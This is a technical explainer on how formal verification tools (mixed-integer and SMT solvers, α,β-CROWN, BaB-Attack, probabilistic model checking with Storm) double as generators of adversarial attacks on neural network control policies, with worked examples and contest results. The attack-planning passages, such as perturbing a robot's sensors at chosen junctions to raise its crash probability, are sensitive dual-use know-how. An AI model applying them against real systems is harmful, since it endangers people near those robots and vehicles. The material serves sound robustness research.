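# Formal verification tools as attack generators against learned policies

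## Learned policies, verifiers and counterexamples

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to hardware and conventional software, and over the past decade researchers have extended it to neural networks. The program that attempts the proof is called a verifier. If the system does not meet the requirement, the verifier can often return a counterexample, which is a specific input or sequence of events that makes the system fail. Developers use counterexamples to find and repair faults, but an attacker can use them to cause the same failures, so a verifier can also serve as an attack generator.

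### A policy and its safety property

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. A learned policy comes from training rather than from a programmer, and is usually a neural network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot navigating around obstacles. Its network receives distance readings from a lidar (a laser range sensor) and the direction of the goal, and outputs one score each for going forward, turning left and turning right. The robot takes the action with the highest score.

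The standard model for such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the robot, a state includes its position, its speed and the positions of the obstacles. Running the policy in this model produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of alternating states and actions.

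A safety property states that something bad never happens. A property of a single decision might require that "forward" never gets the highest score when an obstacle stands directly ahead. A property of whole trajectories might require that the robot never reaches a collision from any starting state in a given set. Proving that each decision is safe does not prove that the trajectory is safe. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in an accident, because small errors add up over a long run.

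Sensors are noisy and attackers can tamper with them, so a useful property has to cover more than one exact set of readings. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an observation. In the most common version, each number in the observation may shift by at most ε, independently of the others. With a budget of 5 centimetres, a true lidar reading of 80 centimetres could arrive as anything from 75 to 85, and the reading from each of the other beams could shift by a different amount within the same limit. The allowed set C contains all the observations within the budget.

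### One search for the prover and the attacker

Let h(x) be the safety margin of the policy on observation x. For the robot facing an obstacle, h(x) is the higher of the scores for left and right, minus the score for forward. The safety property then takes the form that Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, give for neural network verification in general:

for every x in C, h(x) > 0.

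Its negation is:

there is an x in C with h(x) ≤ 0.

Either a property holds for every allowed input, or some allowed input violates it. An attacker tries to find a violating input and a prover tries to show that none exists, so both search the same set for a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest in which every task file defines a counterexample. A tool refutes the property by finding values that meet the definition, or proves it by showing that no values can.

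The equivalence also holds for behaviour over time, with trajectories in place of single inputs. A model checker, the classical tool for this, explores every possible execution of a discrete model of the system. It either confirms that all of them satisfy the requirement or produces a trace that violates it (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*).

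Security researchers had used such a trace as an attack long before anyone verified a neural network. In 1996 Gavin Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, applied the model checker FDR to a protocol by which two computers confirm each other's identity. Alice sends Bob a fresh random number encrypted with Bob's key. Bob returns it along with a random number of his own, encrypted with Alice's key, and Alice sends Bob's number back. Lowe added an intruder who could intercept, replay and forge messages, and asked FDR whether Bob could ever accept a session with Alice that Alice had not started. FDR returned a trace of eight events after which Bob does so:

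- Alice opens an ordinary session with the intruder, who is a legitimate user of the network.
- The intruder passes her random number on to Bob under her name.
- Bob's reply is unreadable to the intruder, who forwards it to Alice.
- Alice takes it for the intruder's own answer, decrypts it and sends back Bob's number, which is all the intruder needs to complete the session with Bob.

The attack had gone unnoticed for 17 years, despite a published proof that the protocol was correct. Catherine Meadows, in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*, traces the error to the proof's assumption that participants do not divulge secrets, whereas the attack needs an intruder who does. Lowe repaired the protocol by putting Bob's name inside Bob's encrypted reply. FDR then found no attack, but it had searched only a system with one initiator and one responder, so Lowe also proved by hand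 that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one.

### Three possible answers

A verifier proves the property, returns a counterexample, or stops without an answer, usually because it has run out of time. The contest that Ladner and colleagues describe awards ten points for a proof or a counterexample and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong result. Nobody knows the right answers to most tasks in advance, so when tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply an input that produces it. In the main track of 2026, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 tasks, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Many of the contest's networks are image classifiers, but some are policies, including 45 networks of 300 neurons each that issue turn advisories to aircraft.

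A verifier is sound if everything it reports as safe is safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove safe everything that is safe. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a tool that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A sound method can also be implemented incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested four well-known verifiers on small classifiers with known counterexamples, and three of the verifiers reported some false properties as proved. For two of the three, the cause was a shared software library that silently computed wrong bounds for one type of layer.

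A complete verifier may run out of time before it reaches an answer. Verifying common piecewise-linear networks is NP-hard, which in practice means that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of nonlinear units. Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 undecided. On the hardest of the six networks, it left 14 per cent undecided.

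A proof is more useful to a defender than any amount of testing because it covers every input in the allowed set, including those no tester would have tried. It covers nothing outside that set, so an attacker who learns of the proof can stop looking inside the set and turn to whatever the proved statement leaves out. A counterexample gives the defender a reproducible fault, and it gives the attacker a finished attack if the attacker can bring the situation about. An "unknown" result, the easiest to misread, is not evidence of safety, and an attacker who sees where the proofs failed has at least a hint of where to search next.

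### Spurious counterexamples and replay

Modern verifiers get much of their speed from approximation. They compute a set that contains every output a network can produce, along with some it can't. If nothing in this set is unsafe, the policy is safe, and if everything in it is unsafe, the policy fails. If only part of the set is unsafe, that part may consist entirely of outputs the network never produces.

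A small example shows how a verifier can produce a spurious counterexample. Suppose that a sensor error x lies between −1 and 1, and that a network computes a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x) and the margin h = 1.5 − a − b. For any x, one of a and b is zero and the other is at most 1, so h never drops below 0.5 and the policy is safe. A verifier that bounds a and b separately finds only that each lies between 0 and 1, so it must allow for a = b = 1, where h = −0.5. This counterexample is spurious because no sensor error produces it. The usual remedy is branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and discards each case whose bound rules out a failure. Here, splitting at x = 0 is enough, because a is always zero when x ≤ 0 and b is always zero when x ≥ 0, which raises the lower bound on h to 0.5 in both cases.

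The same problem is harder to remove in larger systems. When a policy carries memory from step to step, a verifier has to bound what that memory can contain. Marzari and colleagues warn that these bounds can include memory states that no real history would produce, which can lead the verifier to report failures that cannot occur. Meadows had the same problem in the 1990s with her own protocol analyser. To keep the search manageable, the user could search for one part of an insecure state at a time, but the analyser sometimes found a route to that part when the whole state was unreachable. She had to check such attacks by hand.

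The general safeguard is to replay the counterexample on the real system and see whether the failure occurs there too. In the 2026 contest, the organisers ran every reported input through one fixed program for executing networks. They gave full credit for a violation only if the input met the specification exactly and the output broke the property. Outputs that missed by no more than 0.0001 went into a separate category, since rounding differs between programs. This kind of replay tests only the network. When a counterexample unfolds over many steps, errors in the environment model matter too. If the simulated robot brakes more slowly than the real one, a collision in the model may never happen in the real corridor. Checking this requires a replay on the robot or on a simulator more accurate than the verifier's model. The same mismatch can also hide real failures, and replaying reported counterexamples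 won't reveal them.

### What the attacker can change, and what the attacker must know

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy itself. Rewards matter only during training.

Changing observations alters what the policy reads but not the true state of the world. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), such a change affects the future only if it alters the policy's decision, whereas a change to the environment alters everything that follows. The survey gives the example of a self-driving car that decides to change lanes while the attacker modifies the speed of the vehicles around it. The two kinds of attack also require different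 access. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) notes that attacks on observations usually require real-time access to the agent. Its own attack makes static changes to the surroundings, like leaving a trolley in a corridor before a robot comes past.

The attacker may also be another agent in the same environment, acting within the rules. *UNIDOOR* (2025) cites work in which trained opponents of this kind, called adversarial policies, beat superhuman Go programs. *UNIDOOR* itself concerns attacks on the policy's network. Someone who can interfere with training can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the policy behave as the attacker chooses. A proof holds only for the weights the verifier checked, so it does not protect against later tampering.

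In a verification problem, what an attacker controls determines the set that the verifier searches. Control of the observations gives the set C from the robot example, control of the surroundings gives a set of starting states or possible dynamics, and control of an opponent gives a set of moves at every step. A result for one of these sets gives no information about the others.

Verifiers also need detailed information about the system. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, made with little more than the ability to submit queries, and grey-box attacks, which fall in between. The verification described so far is white-box, because the tool takes the network file, including the weights, as input. Verifying properties of whole trajectories also requires a model of the environment. The developer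 normally has both, and an auditor under contract may too. Most of the tools are free to download, but an outsider has the weights only if the developer has published them or someone has leaked or stolen them. Without the weights, an attacker can build a substitute network, find failures in it, and try them on the target. NIST lists such transfer among the established black-box methods, but a failure that depends on the substitute's exact weights may well not occur in the target.

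Most attackers who have the weights would begin with a gradient attack rather than a verifier. This is the standard method and the baseline for everything that follows. It computes how the margin responds to a small change in each input number, then moves the input in the direction that lowers the margin. The fast gradient sign method takes one such step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many, and after each one pulls the input back inside the budget. These attacks are quick and work on networks far too large for a solver, but they follow the slope from a limited number of starting points, so failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. A solver-based search divides up the whole allowed set and can prove that no failure exists, but it needs so much computation that it is mostly limited to small networks. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small classifiers on synthetic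 data to contain 206 hidden counterexamples, and PGD could not find any of them with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. The verifiers, with 100 seconds per task, also missed most of them. Many verifiers run a gradient attack first and start the slower search only if it fails.

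## Attacks on a single decision with constraint solvers

The simplest target for an attacker is a single decision. The attacker has one true observation, a budget for changing it, and a chosen action that the policy would not normally take. A constraint solver works from a description of the whole network as equations and inequalities, whereas a gradient attack follows the slope of the margin. The solver searches for an observation that satisfies all of these constraints and makes the policy fail.

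Researchers have developed these methods mostly on image classifiers. A classifier gives every label a score and picks the highest, as the robot's network does with its three actions, so the methods work unchanged on such policies. The success rates and running times may be quite different from those on image classifiers.

### One on/off variable per neuron

Most networks that verifiers handle consist of linear layers and ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs y = max(0, z). It is off when z is negative and on when z is positive. The difficulty comes from these on/off settings, because once they are all fixed, the network is a linear function that standard methods can minimise quickly.

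A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables can take any value in a range and others only whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give a neuron one whole-number variable a, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose that z always lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. Four inequalities then describe the neuron exactly:

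- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 turns y ≤ u·a into y ≤ 0, so the output y must be zero, and y ≥ z then restricts z to z ≤ 0. Setting a = 1 turns the last inequality into y ≤ z, so the output must equal z, and y ≥ 0 then rules out negative values.

The full program also contains an equation for each linear layer and limits on the observation. Each reading has to stay within ε of its true value and within the range that the sensor can produce. Under these constraints, the solver minimises the margin f(x), which the attacker wants to bring down to zero. For a target action t, the margin is the highest score among the other actions minus the score of t. For the robot with "forward" as the target, this is the h(x) of the previous section. The margin has to compare the target with every other action, because the target could outscore the policy's original choice while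 a third action scores higher than both. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to build such "and" and "or" conditions into the network as extra layers, so that the solver only has to handle one output.

If the minimum is positive, no observation within the budget makes the policy take the target action. If it is zero or negative, the observation that produces it is an attack. The solver can often stop before it reaches the exact minimum, because any x within the budget with f(x) ≤ 0 is an attack, and any lower bound above zero proves that no attack exists.

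Many neurons need no on/off variable. If z cannot change sign anywhere in the allowed set, the neuron is stable, and the program can treat it as permanently on or off. Smaller budgets leave more neurons stable. Tjeng and colleagues credit this, along with a similar shortcut for the output scores, for their success on networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. On a handwritten-digit classifier trained to be robust, their method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. The average rose to 58 seconds when they computed the bounds l and u for all possible images instead of only those within the budget.

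The same work gave the first exact measurement of how often an attacker with a fixed budget can fool a digit classifier. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.1, the solver found an attack for 4.38 per cent of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. A gradient attack could only have given a lower bound on that percentage.

### A one-variable example

Take a policy with a single sensor reading x and the margin

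f(x) = 0.3 − 0.2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 0.5).

The true reading is 0.1, where the margin f is 0.28 and the policy acts correctly. With a budget of 1, the attacker can present any reading from −0.9 to 1.1. The slope of f at 0.1 is −0.2, so gradient descent increases the reading. The slope stays the same up to the edge of the budget, where the search stops at f(1.1) = 0.08 without finding an attack.

The network has two neurons and so four on/off patterns. Within each possible pattern, f is a straight line:

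- **ReLU(x) on, the other neuron off:** x lies between 0 and 1.1, and f = 0.3 − 0.2x. The lowest value is 0.08.
- **Both off:** x lies between −0.5 and 0, and f = 0.3 throughout.
- **ReLU(x) off, the other neuron on:** x lies between −0.9 and −0.5, and f = 0.8 + x. The lowest value is −0.1, at x = −0.9.
- **Both on:** this cannot happen, because x would have to be at least 0 and at most −0.5.

The reading −0.9 is therefore an attack. Gradient descent missed it because the path to it first goes uphill and then crosses a flat stretch. Random restarts would help here, since one starting point in five lies left of −0.5 and leads to the attack. With hundreds of inputs, useful starting points can be so rare that random restarts miss them all, as happened with the counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues planted.

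With a budget of 0.85, the reading can range from −0.75 to 0.95. The lowest margins in the three possible patterns are now 0.11, 0.3 and 0.05. All are positive, so the check proves that the policy is safe at this budget. The margin first reaches zero at x = −0.8, which is 0.9 away from the true reading, so no attack with a smaller change exists.

### Early solvers and minimal attacks

An attack that uses the smallest possible change, like the reading of −0.8, is a provably minimal adversarial example. A solver can find one by minimising the size of the change, or by repeating the yes-or-no check at different budgets and halving the interval of uncertainty each time. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did early work on such examples in 2017. A minimal change is useful to an attacker if larger changes are easier to detect. Defenders can also use it to measure how far attacks that need less computation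 are from the best possible result.

The first solvers to handle networks of a useful size used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver combines a search over logical choices, here the on/off settings, with a procedure that checks whether the arithmetic allows each combination. Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the best-known early example, in 2017 and followed it with Marabou in 2019. Their test case was ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on turns, which the annual contest still uses. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 contest, three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task, though on newer hardware.

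The mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues found minimal changes 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. The SMT approach is still in use, though. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track in 2026, learns from conflicts as SMT solvers do. When it finds that a combination of settings is impossible, it records the reason and skips other combinations that would fail in the same way.

### Bounding many patterns at once

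Listing every pattern works for two neurons but not for thousands. Branch and bound avoids listing most patterns by discarding many at once. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and several other published methods are special cases of branch and bound.

In the one-variable example with a budget of 1, ReLU(x) is at most 1.1 and the other neuron outputs at most 0.4, so f is at least 0.3 − 0.22 − 0.4 = −0.32. This bound is negative, so it doesn't rule out an attack, and the search splits on whether ReLU(x) is on. If ReLU(x) is on, x is at least 0 and the other neuron must be off. This raises the bound to 0.08, so the search discards the case. If ReLU(x) is off, the bound is −0.1, so the search splits again and finds the attack at x = −0.9.

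The better the bounds, the fewer splits the search needs. At a budget of 0.85, bounding the neurons separately gives −0.14, although the policy is safe. As with the spurious counterexample in the previous section, the bound allows for two outputs that cannot occur together. A linear bound avoids this by keeping track of how each output depends on x. Over its range, each ReLU lies below the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Putting these two lines into the formula gives, with rounding,

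f(x) ≥ 0.076 + 0.035x,

which is lowest at x = −0.75, where it equals 0.05. That proves safety without a single split. The bound is exact here because this f is unusually simple. In a deep network, the errors build up from layer to layer and splitting becomes necessary.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, combines branch and bound with linear bounds of this kind, which it propagates through the network layer by layer. An unstable neuron also needs a straight line below it, and many slopes are valid, so the tool adjusts the slopes (the α in its name) to make the final bound as high as possible. The β part accounts for whether a neuron is on or off after a split. These calculations run on graphics processors, which can bound thousands of cases at once. For smaller networks, the tool can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, using its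 own bounds as l and u.

### BaB-Attack

A verifier built to produce proofs is not necessarily good at producing attacks. To complete a proof, it has to deal with every case, so it usually works on the case with the worst bound first. Its search tree becomes wide but stays shallow. An actual attack lies at the bottom of the tree, where every neuron has a setting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, reorganised the search to get there quickly. Their method, BaB-Attack, works as follows:

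1. **Collect near misses.** A gradient attack with varied starting points produces inputs whose margin is small but still positive. The method stores the best of them along with their on/off patterns.
2. **Search downwards with verifier bounds.** The method splits on eight neurons at once, which gives 256 cases, and α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on the margin for each. Cases with a positive bound cannot contain an attack and drop out. From the rest, the method draws a limited number at random, favouring those with lower bounds, then splits each of them on eight more neurons. This is a beam search: it follows a fixed number of branches and abandons the others. The preference is mild, so a case with a bound of −10 is about 2.5 times as likely to go forward as one with −1.
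3. **Dive.** Well before the beam search reaches the bottom, the method passes its most promising cases to a mixed-integer solver. It also fixes the neurons that had the same setting in all the near misses, on the guess that a real attack will share those settings. The solver then has a much smaller problem.
4. **Search around the near misses.** In parallel, the method takes a good near miss and keeps most of its on/off settings. It frees the neurons on which the stored near misses disagree, and the solver looks for the best settings for those. If the result is still not an attack, it joins the collection and can serve as a new starting point.

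Such a search could also prove safety if it had unlimited time and kept a record of the branches it abandoned. Zhang and colleagues gave up proof for speed, so an input may still be vulnerable when BaB-Attack finds no attack.

They tested the method only on hard instances, which are images that no earlier attack had fooled the classifier on and that the verifier had not proved safe. To find them, they ran three strong attacks on 10,000 test images for each of eight image classifiers. Two of these were gradient attacks with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the images that remained. Six of the classifiers yielded 3,200 hard instances in total, while the other two yielded almost none because their training had made them easy to verify.

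The evaluation compared BaB-Attack with a generic mixed-integer solver that had the same one-hour limit and the same high-quality bounds. On one classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST), BaB-Attack broke 32 of 616 hard instances in about 167 seconds on average, and the generic solver broke 20 in about 2,210 seconds. On one classifier of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), BaB-Attack broke 26 of 1,207 in 66 seconds on average, and the solver broke 9 in 938 seconds. These averages leave out runs that reached the time limit, so they cover only successful attacks and are not the expected time for an arbitrary image. On three of the other classifiers, the two methods broke equal numbers of instances (20, 3 and 1), and on the last, BaB-Attack broke 6 and the solver broke 3.

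BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 hard instances across the six classifiers, or less than 3 per cent, and most remained undecided. The gain also looks small next to that of faster attacks. On the digit classifier with 616 hard instances, those attacks had already broken 2,271 images, and BaB-Attack added 32. An attacker who needs only one failure, on any input, has little reason to run it. The method is more useful to someone who needs a failure on a particular input, or to an evaluator who wants to know how many failures the faster attacks miss.

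Zhang and colleagues also switched off parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On that digit classifier, a random downward search succeeded on 4 images. Guiding it with the verifier's bounds raised this to 6, and adding diving raised it to 10. The guided search combined with the search around near misses succeeded on 31, and all the parts together succeeded on 32. Most of the success there came from the near-miss search, which starts a solver close to where a gradient attack stopped. The verifier's bounds helped more on the smaller digit classifier, where they doubled the random search's successes from 8 to 16 out of 20.

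BaB-Attack takes minutes, compared with seconds for a gradient attack, and Zhang and colleagues do not recommend it for large vision models. They have since added it to α,β-CROWN, which is free to download.

### Network sizes and counterexample rates in 2026

The most recent evidence of what solvers can handle comes from the 2026 contest, whose networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier, but some of those properties allow changes to only one pixel. On two classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it left 40 of 200 tasks undecided. Another set of 120 tasks uses networks designed to be harder to verify. Each computes exactly the same function as a simpler original but has fewer stable neurons. Some tools left many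 of these tasks undecided, but α,β-CROWN settled all of them.

In the main track, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 35 per cent of the 3,373 tasks. The task designers chose the budgets and filtered the inputs, so this figure is not an estimate of how many deployed networks are vulnerable. For one set of image classifiers, they removed every image on which a gradient attack succeeded. More than half of the counterexamples, 662 of 1,182, come from one set of tasks on a small sentence classifier.

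An attacker may not need a verifier to find most of these failures. The organisers included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs a gradient attack and then tries one round of linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 175 fewer than α,β-CROWN. Of those 175, 95 come from six sets of tasks on which SuperSimple settled nothing, so the cause there may be the tool and not gradient attacks in general. Another 45 come from tasks that Zhou and colleagues' method had made resistant to gradient attacks, and 16 from logic puzzles encoded as networks. The largest share of the remaining 19 is nine failures of the ACAS Xu aircraft policies, for which SuperSimple found 38 of the 47 known counterexamples.

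The main track includes four sets of tasks from control. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, with SuperSimple as the baseline.

| System | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Found by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advisories for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 38 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
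| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | none |
| Aircraft taxiing, compared with a linear approximation | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 1 |

A further set, on adaptive cruise control, belonged to the second track. There α,β-CROWN settled all 50 tasks, 16 of them with a counterexample.

The policies in the table are tiny by the standards of current AI systems and have at most six inputs, which makes them easy to verify and to attack by simpler methods. SobolBox treats each network as a black box. It spreads test points evenly over the allowed set, then improves the most promising ones by numerical search. It found 42 of the 47 ACAS Xu counterexamples, more than SuperSimple did with full access to the weights. An attacker who can query a small policy many times and read its exact scores may therefore need neither the weights nor a verifier. The advantage shrinks as the number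 of inputs grows. On the sentence classifier, which has 30 inputs, SobolBox found 203 of the 662 counterexamples within a limit of 20 seconds per task.

Building a competitive solver has also become easier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding assistant to build the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months. Vibecheck found 1,161 counterexamples.

### Exponential worst cases

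The worst-case time grows exponentially because each additional unstable neuron can double the number of patterns. Fifty unstable neurons allow about 10^15 patterns. Good bounds usually eliminate nearly all of these, but no known method does so for every network.

The logic puzzles in the contest show why such a method is unlikely. The task in each puzzle is to determine whether some assignment of true/false variables makes a formula true. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned each variable into a network input between 0 and 1. One half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half gives a positive output if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample then exists only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve every such formula quickly, and computer scientists have searched for decades without finding an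 algorithm that can do that.

In practice, solvers do not always take the worst-case time. α,β-CROWN solved all 100 of these puzzles, which have up to 100 variables each. But neither an attacker nor a defender can tell in advance whether a given problem will be solved quickly or take impractically long.

### A wrong action is not yet a failure

A solver that succeeds on a single decision shows that the policy can take the wrong action once. Whether this does any harm depends on what happens next. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), an early study of gradient attacks on policies that play Atari games, includes examples from Pong in which a slightly altered screen makes the policy miss the ball and lose the point. The same wrong move would probably do no harm with the ball at the far end of the court, because the paddle would have time to return. Similarly, if the robot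 turns right where it would normally turn left, it may get around the obstacle just as safely.

One remedy is to include the consequences in the property. The task set on safety certificates does this by putting both the policy and a model of the system's motion in the network that the solver checks. The certificate marks a set of states as safe, and the solver tries to prove that the system stays in the set after one step from any state in it. If it succeeds, a system that starts in the set never leaves it, so checking one step covers a run of any length. A counterexample is weaker evidence. It identifies a state in the set that is unsafe or from which the system can leave the set in one step, but the system may never visit that state in normal operation. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) takes a similar approach, combining bounds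 on the network's output with control theory to find a set that the system cannot leave while an attacker keeps disturbing its inputs.

An attacker who can interfere at every step has a different objective from the smallest margin. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) defines the best attacker as the one who minimises the policy's total reward over time. In the notation used so far, the value that the attacker leaves the policy in state s is

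V(s) = min over x in C(s) of E[ r + γ·V(s′) ],

where C(s) contains the observations that the budget allows in state s, the policy acts on the false observation x, r is the resulting reward, and s′ is the next state. The margin does not appear in this formula. An observation that barely tips the policy into a disastrous action is worth more to the attacker than one that pushes it firmly into a harmless one.

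A single-decision solver can also help plan an attack over many steps. If the policy has only a few discrete actions, the attacker can run the solver once for each target action to list the actions they can induce in that state within the budget. Choosing from these lists at each step is a planning problem, which also requires a model of how the environment responds.

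## Attack strategies over many steps from probabilistic model checking

An attacker who knows which actions they can induce in each state still has to decide when to induce them. Tampering at one step affects which state the policy reaches next, and so does chance in the environment. A probabilistic model checker can do this planning exactly. It takes a model with states, actions and probabilities and computes the probability of a specified event. If the model leaves some choices open, it computes the highest and lowest probability over all ways of making them. Most experiments so far use small simulated worlds, such as grid games, and policies that are neural networks with two to four layers.

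### From a policy to a Markov chain

An MDP leaves the choice of action open in every state, and a fixed policy closes it. What remains is a Markov chain, a model in which each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state. If the policy π always takes the same action in a given state, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability P(s, π(s), s′). If the policy picks its actions at random, with probability π(a | s) for action a, the chain averages over them:

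P_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′).

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives a small example. From state A, going up leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with 0.8, while going down leads to C with 0.4 and to D with 0.6. A policy that goes up 30 per cent of the time turns this into a chain that moves from A to B with probability 0.06, to C with 0.52 and to D with 0.42.

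Most of the work in this area uses the model checker Storm with COOL-MC, a free tool that connects Storm to trained policies. COOL-MC builds the chain from the initial state. It queries the policy for its action there, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The chain therefore includes only states that the policy can reach.

This procedure treats the network as a lookup table. COOL-MC needs only the network's output in each state, so the number of layers and neurons hardly matters, whereas a constraint solver has to account for every neuron. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the procedure to language models by adding a program that translates each state into a text prompt and the model's reply into an action. The method requires that the policy has no memory and that states and actions are discrete.

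How the tool interprets the policy can completely change the result. COOL-MC originally assumed that a randomised policy always takes its most likely action. Gross and Spieker compared this shortcut with the full calculation on a simplified version of the Atari game Crazy Climber, in which a climber has to avoid falling objects. The collision probability was 0 with the shortcut and 1 with the policy's real random choices.

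### Two properties in PCTL

The event has to be described in a language that the checker can process. The usual one is probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. Two properties of a delivery robot show how it works:

- **P≤0.01 [ F≤100 collision ]** means that the probability of a collision within the first 100 steps is at most 1 per cent. F stands for "at some point in the future".
- **P≥0.95 [ ¬low_battery U dock ]** means that, with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the robot reaches its dock and its battery does not run low before then. U stands for "until", and ¬ for "not".

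A total reward often can't express such requirements because it adds up what happened without regard to order, and an attacker may care about the order. For example, running out of fuel is a nuisance if a taxi hasn't picked anyone up yet, but it may be dangerous with a passenger on board.

Both properties have yes-or-no answers. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains that Storm can also return the probability itself, which PCTL does not formally allow. This number is usually more informative to an attacker or an auditor than whether it exceeds some threshold.

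### How tampering reopens the choices

Now let an attacker alter what the policy observes. In state s, the budget allows the observations in C(s), and the attacker can cause any action that the policy would take on one of them:

Ω(s) = { π(x) : x in C(s) }.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) calls Ω a permissive policy because it can permit several actions in the same state. C(s) also includes the true observation, so the attacker can always leave the observation unchanged. Where Ω(s) contains more than one action, the attacker chooses among them, which turns the Markov chain into an MDP.

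Let p(s) be the highest probability of a crash that the attacker can achieve from state s. It equals 1 if the crash has already happened and 0 if no crash can follow. In every other state,

p(s) = max over a in Ω(s) of Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′).

The checker can solve these equations by starting from a rough guess and updating each state's value from its successors' values until the values settle. It then records which action gave the maximum in each state. The attack strategy is a table that lists, for every true state, an observation that makes the policy take that action. To carry it out, the attacker must know the true state at every step.

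For properties with a single F or U and no time limit, the attacker gains nothing from remembering the past or acting at random. With a time limit, as in F≤100, the best choice can also depend on how many steps are left. For longer sequences of events, the checker has to store in the state which events have already happened.

The same calculation works for an unknown policy. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) replaces Ω(s) with the set of actions that a safety layer permits in state s. The resulting probability of harm holds for any controller that stays within the permitted actions, including one whose observations an attacker has altered. It is more pessimistic, because the calculation counts actions that the actual controller might never take.

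### An attack on two junctions

Suppose a delivery robot passes two junctions, J and K, and picks up its cargo at K. At J its policy sends it left, which is always safe. Tampering can make it go right, where it crashes with probability 0.3. Both routes lead to K, where the policy makes the robot drive slowly and it crashes with probability 0.1. Tampering can make it drive fast, which raises the probability to 0.5.

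The checker works backwards. At K, the attacker's best choice is to make the robot drive fast, so p(K) = 0.5. At J, leaving the robot alone gives a crash probability of 0.5, because the robot is then certain to reach K. Sending it right gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The best attack therefore tampers at both junctions, which raises the crash probability from 0.1 to 0.65.

An attacker who wants to destroy the cargo needs a different event, in which the robot passes K and then crashes. Sending it to the right at J now works against the attacker, because 30 per cent of the robots crash before they pick anything up.

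| Where the attacker tampers | Robot crashes | Robot passes K, then crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Only at J | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Only at K | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At both | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The best attack on the cargo leaves J alone and succeeds with probability 0.5, while an attack that pushes the policy into a mistake at every opportunity succeeds with probability only 0.35. A standard gradient attack also pushes for a mistake at every opportunity, because it only lowers the margin of the current decision.

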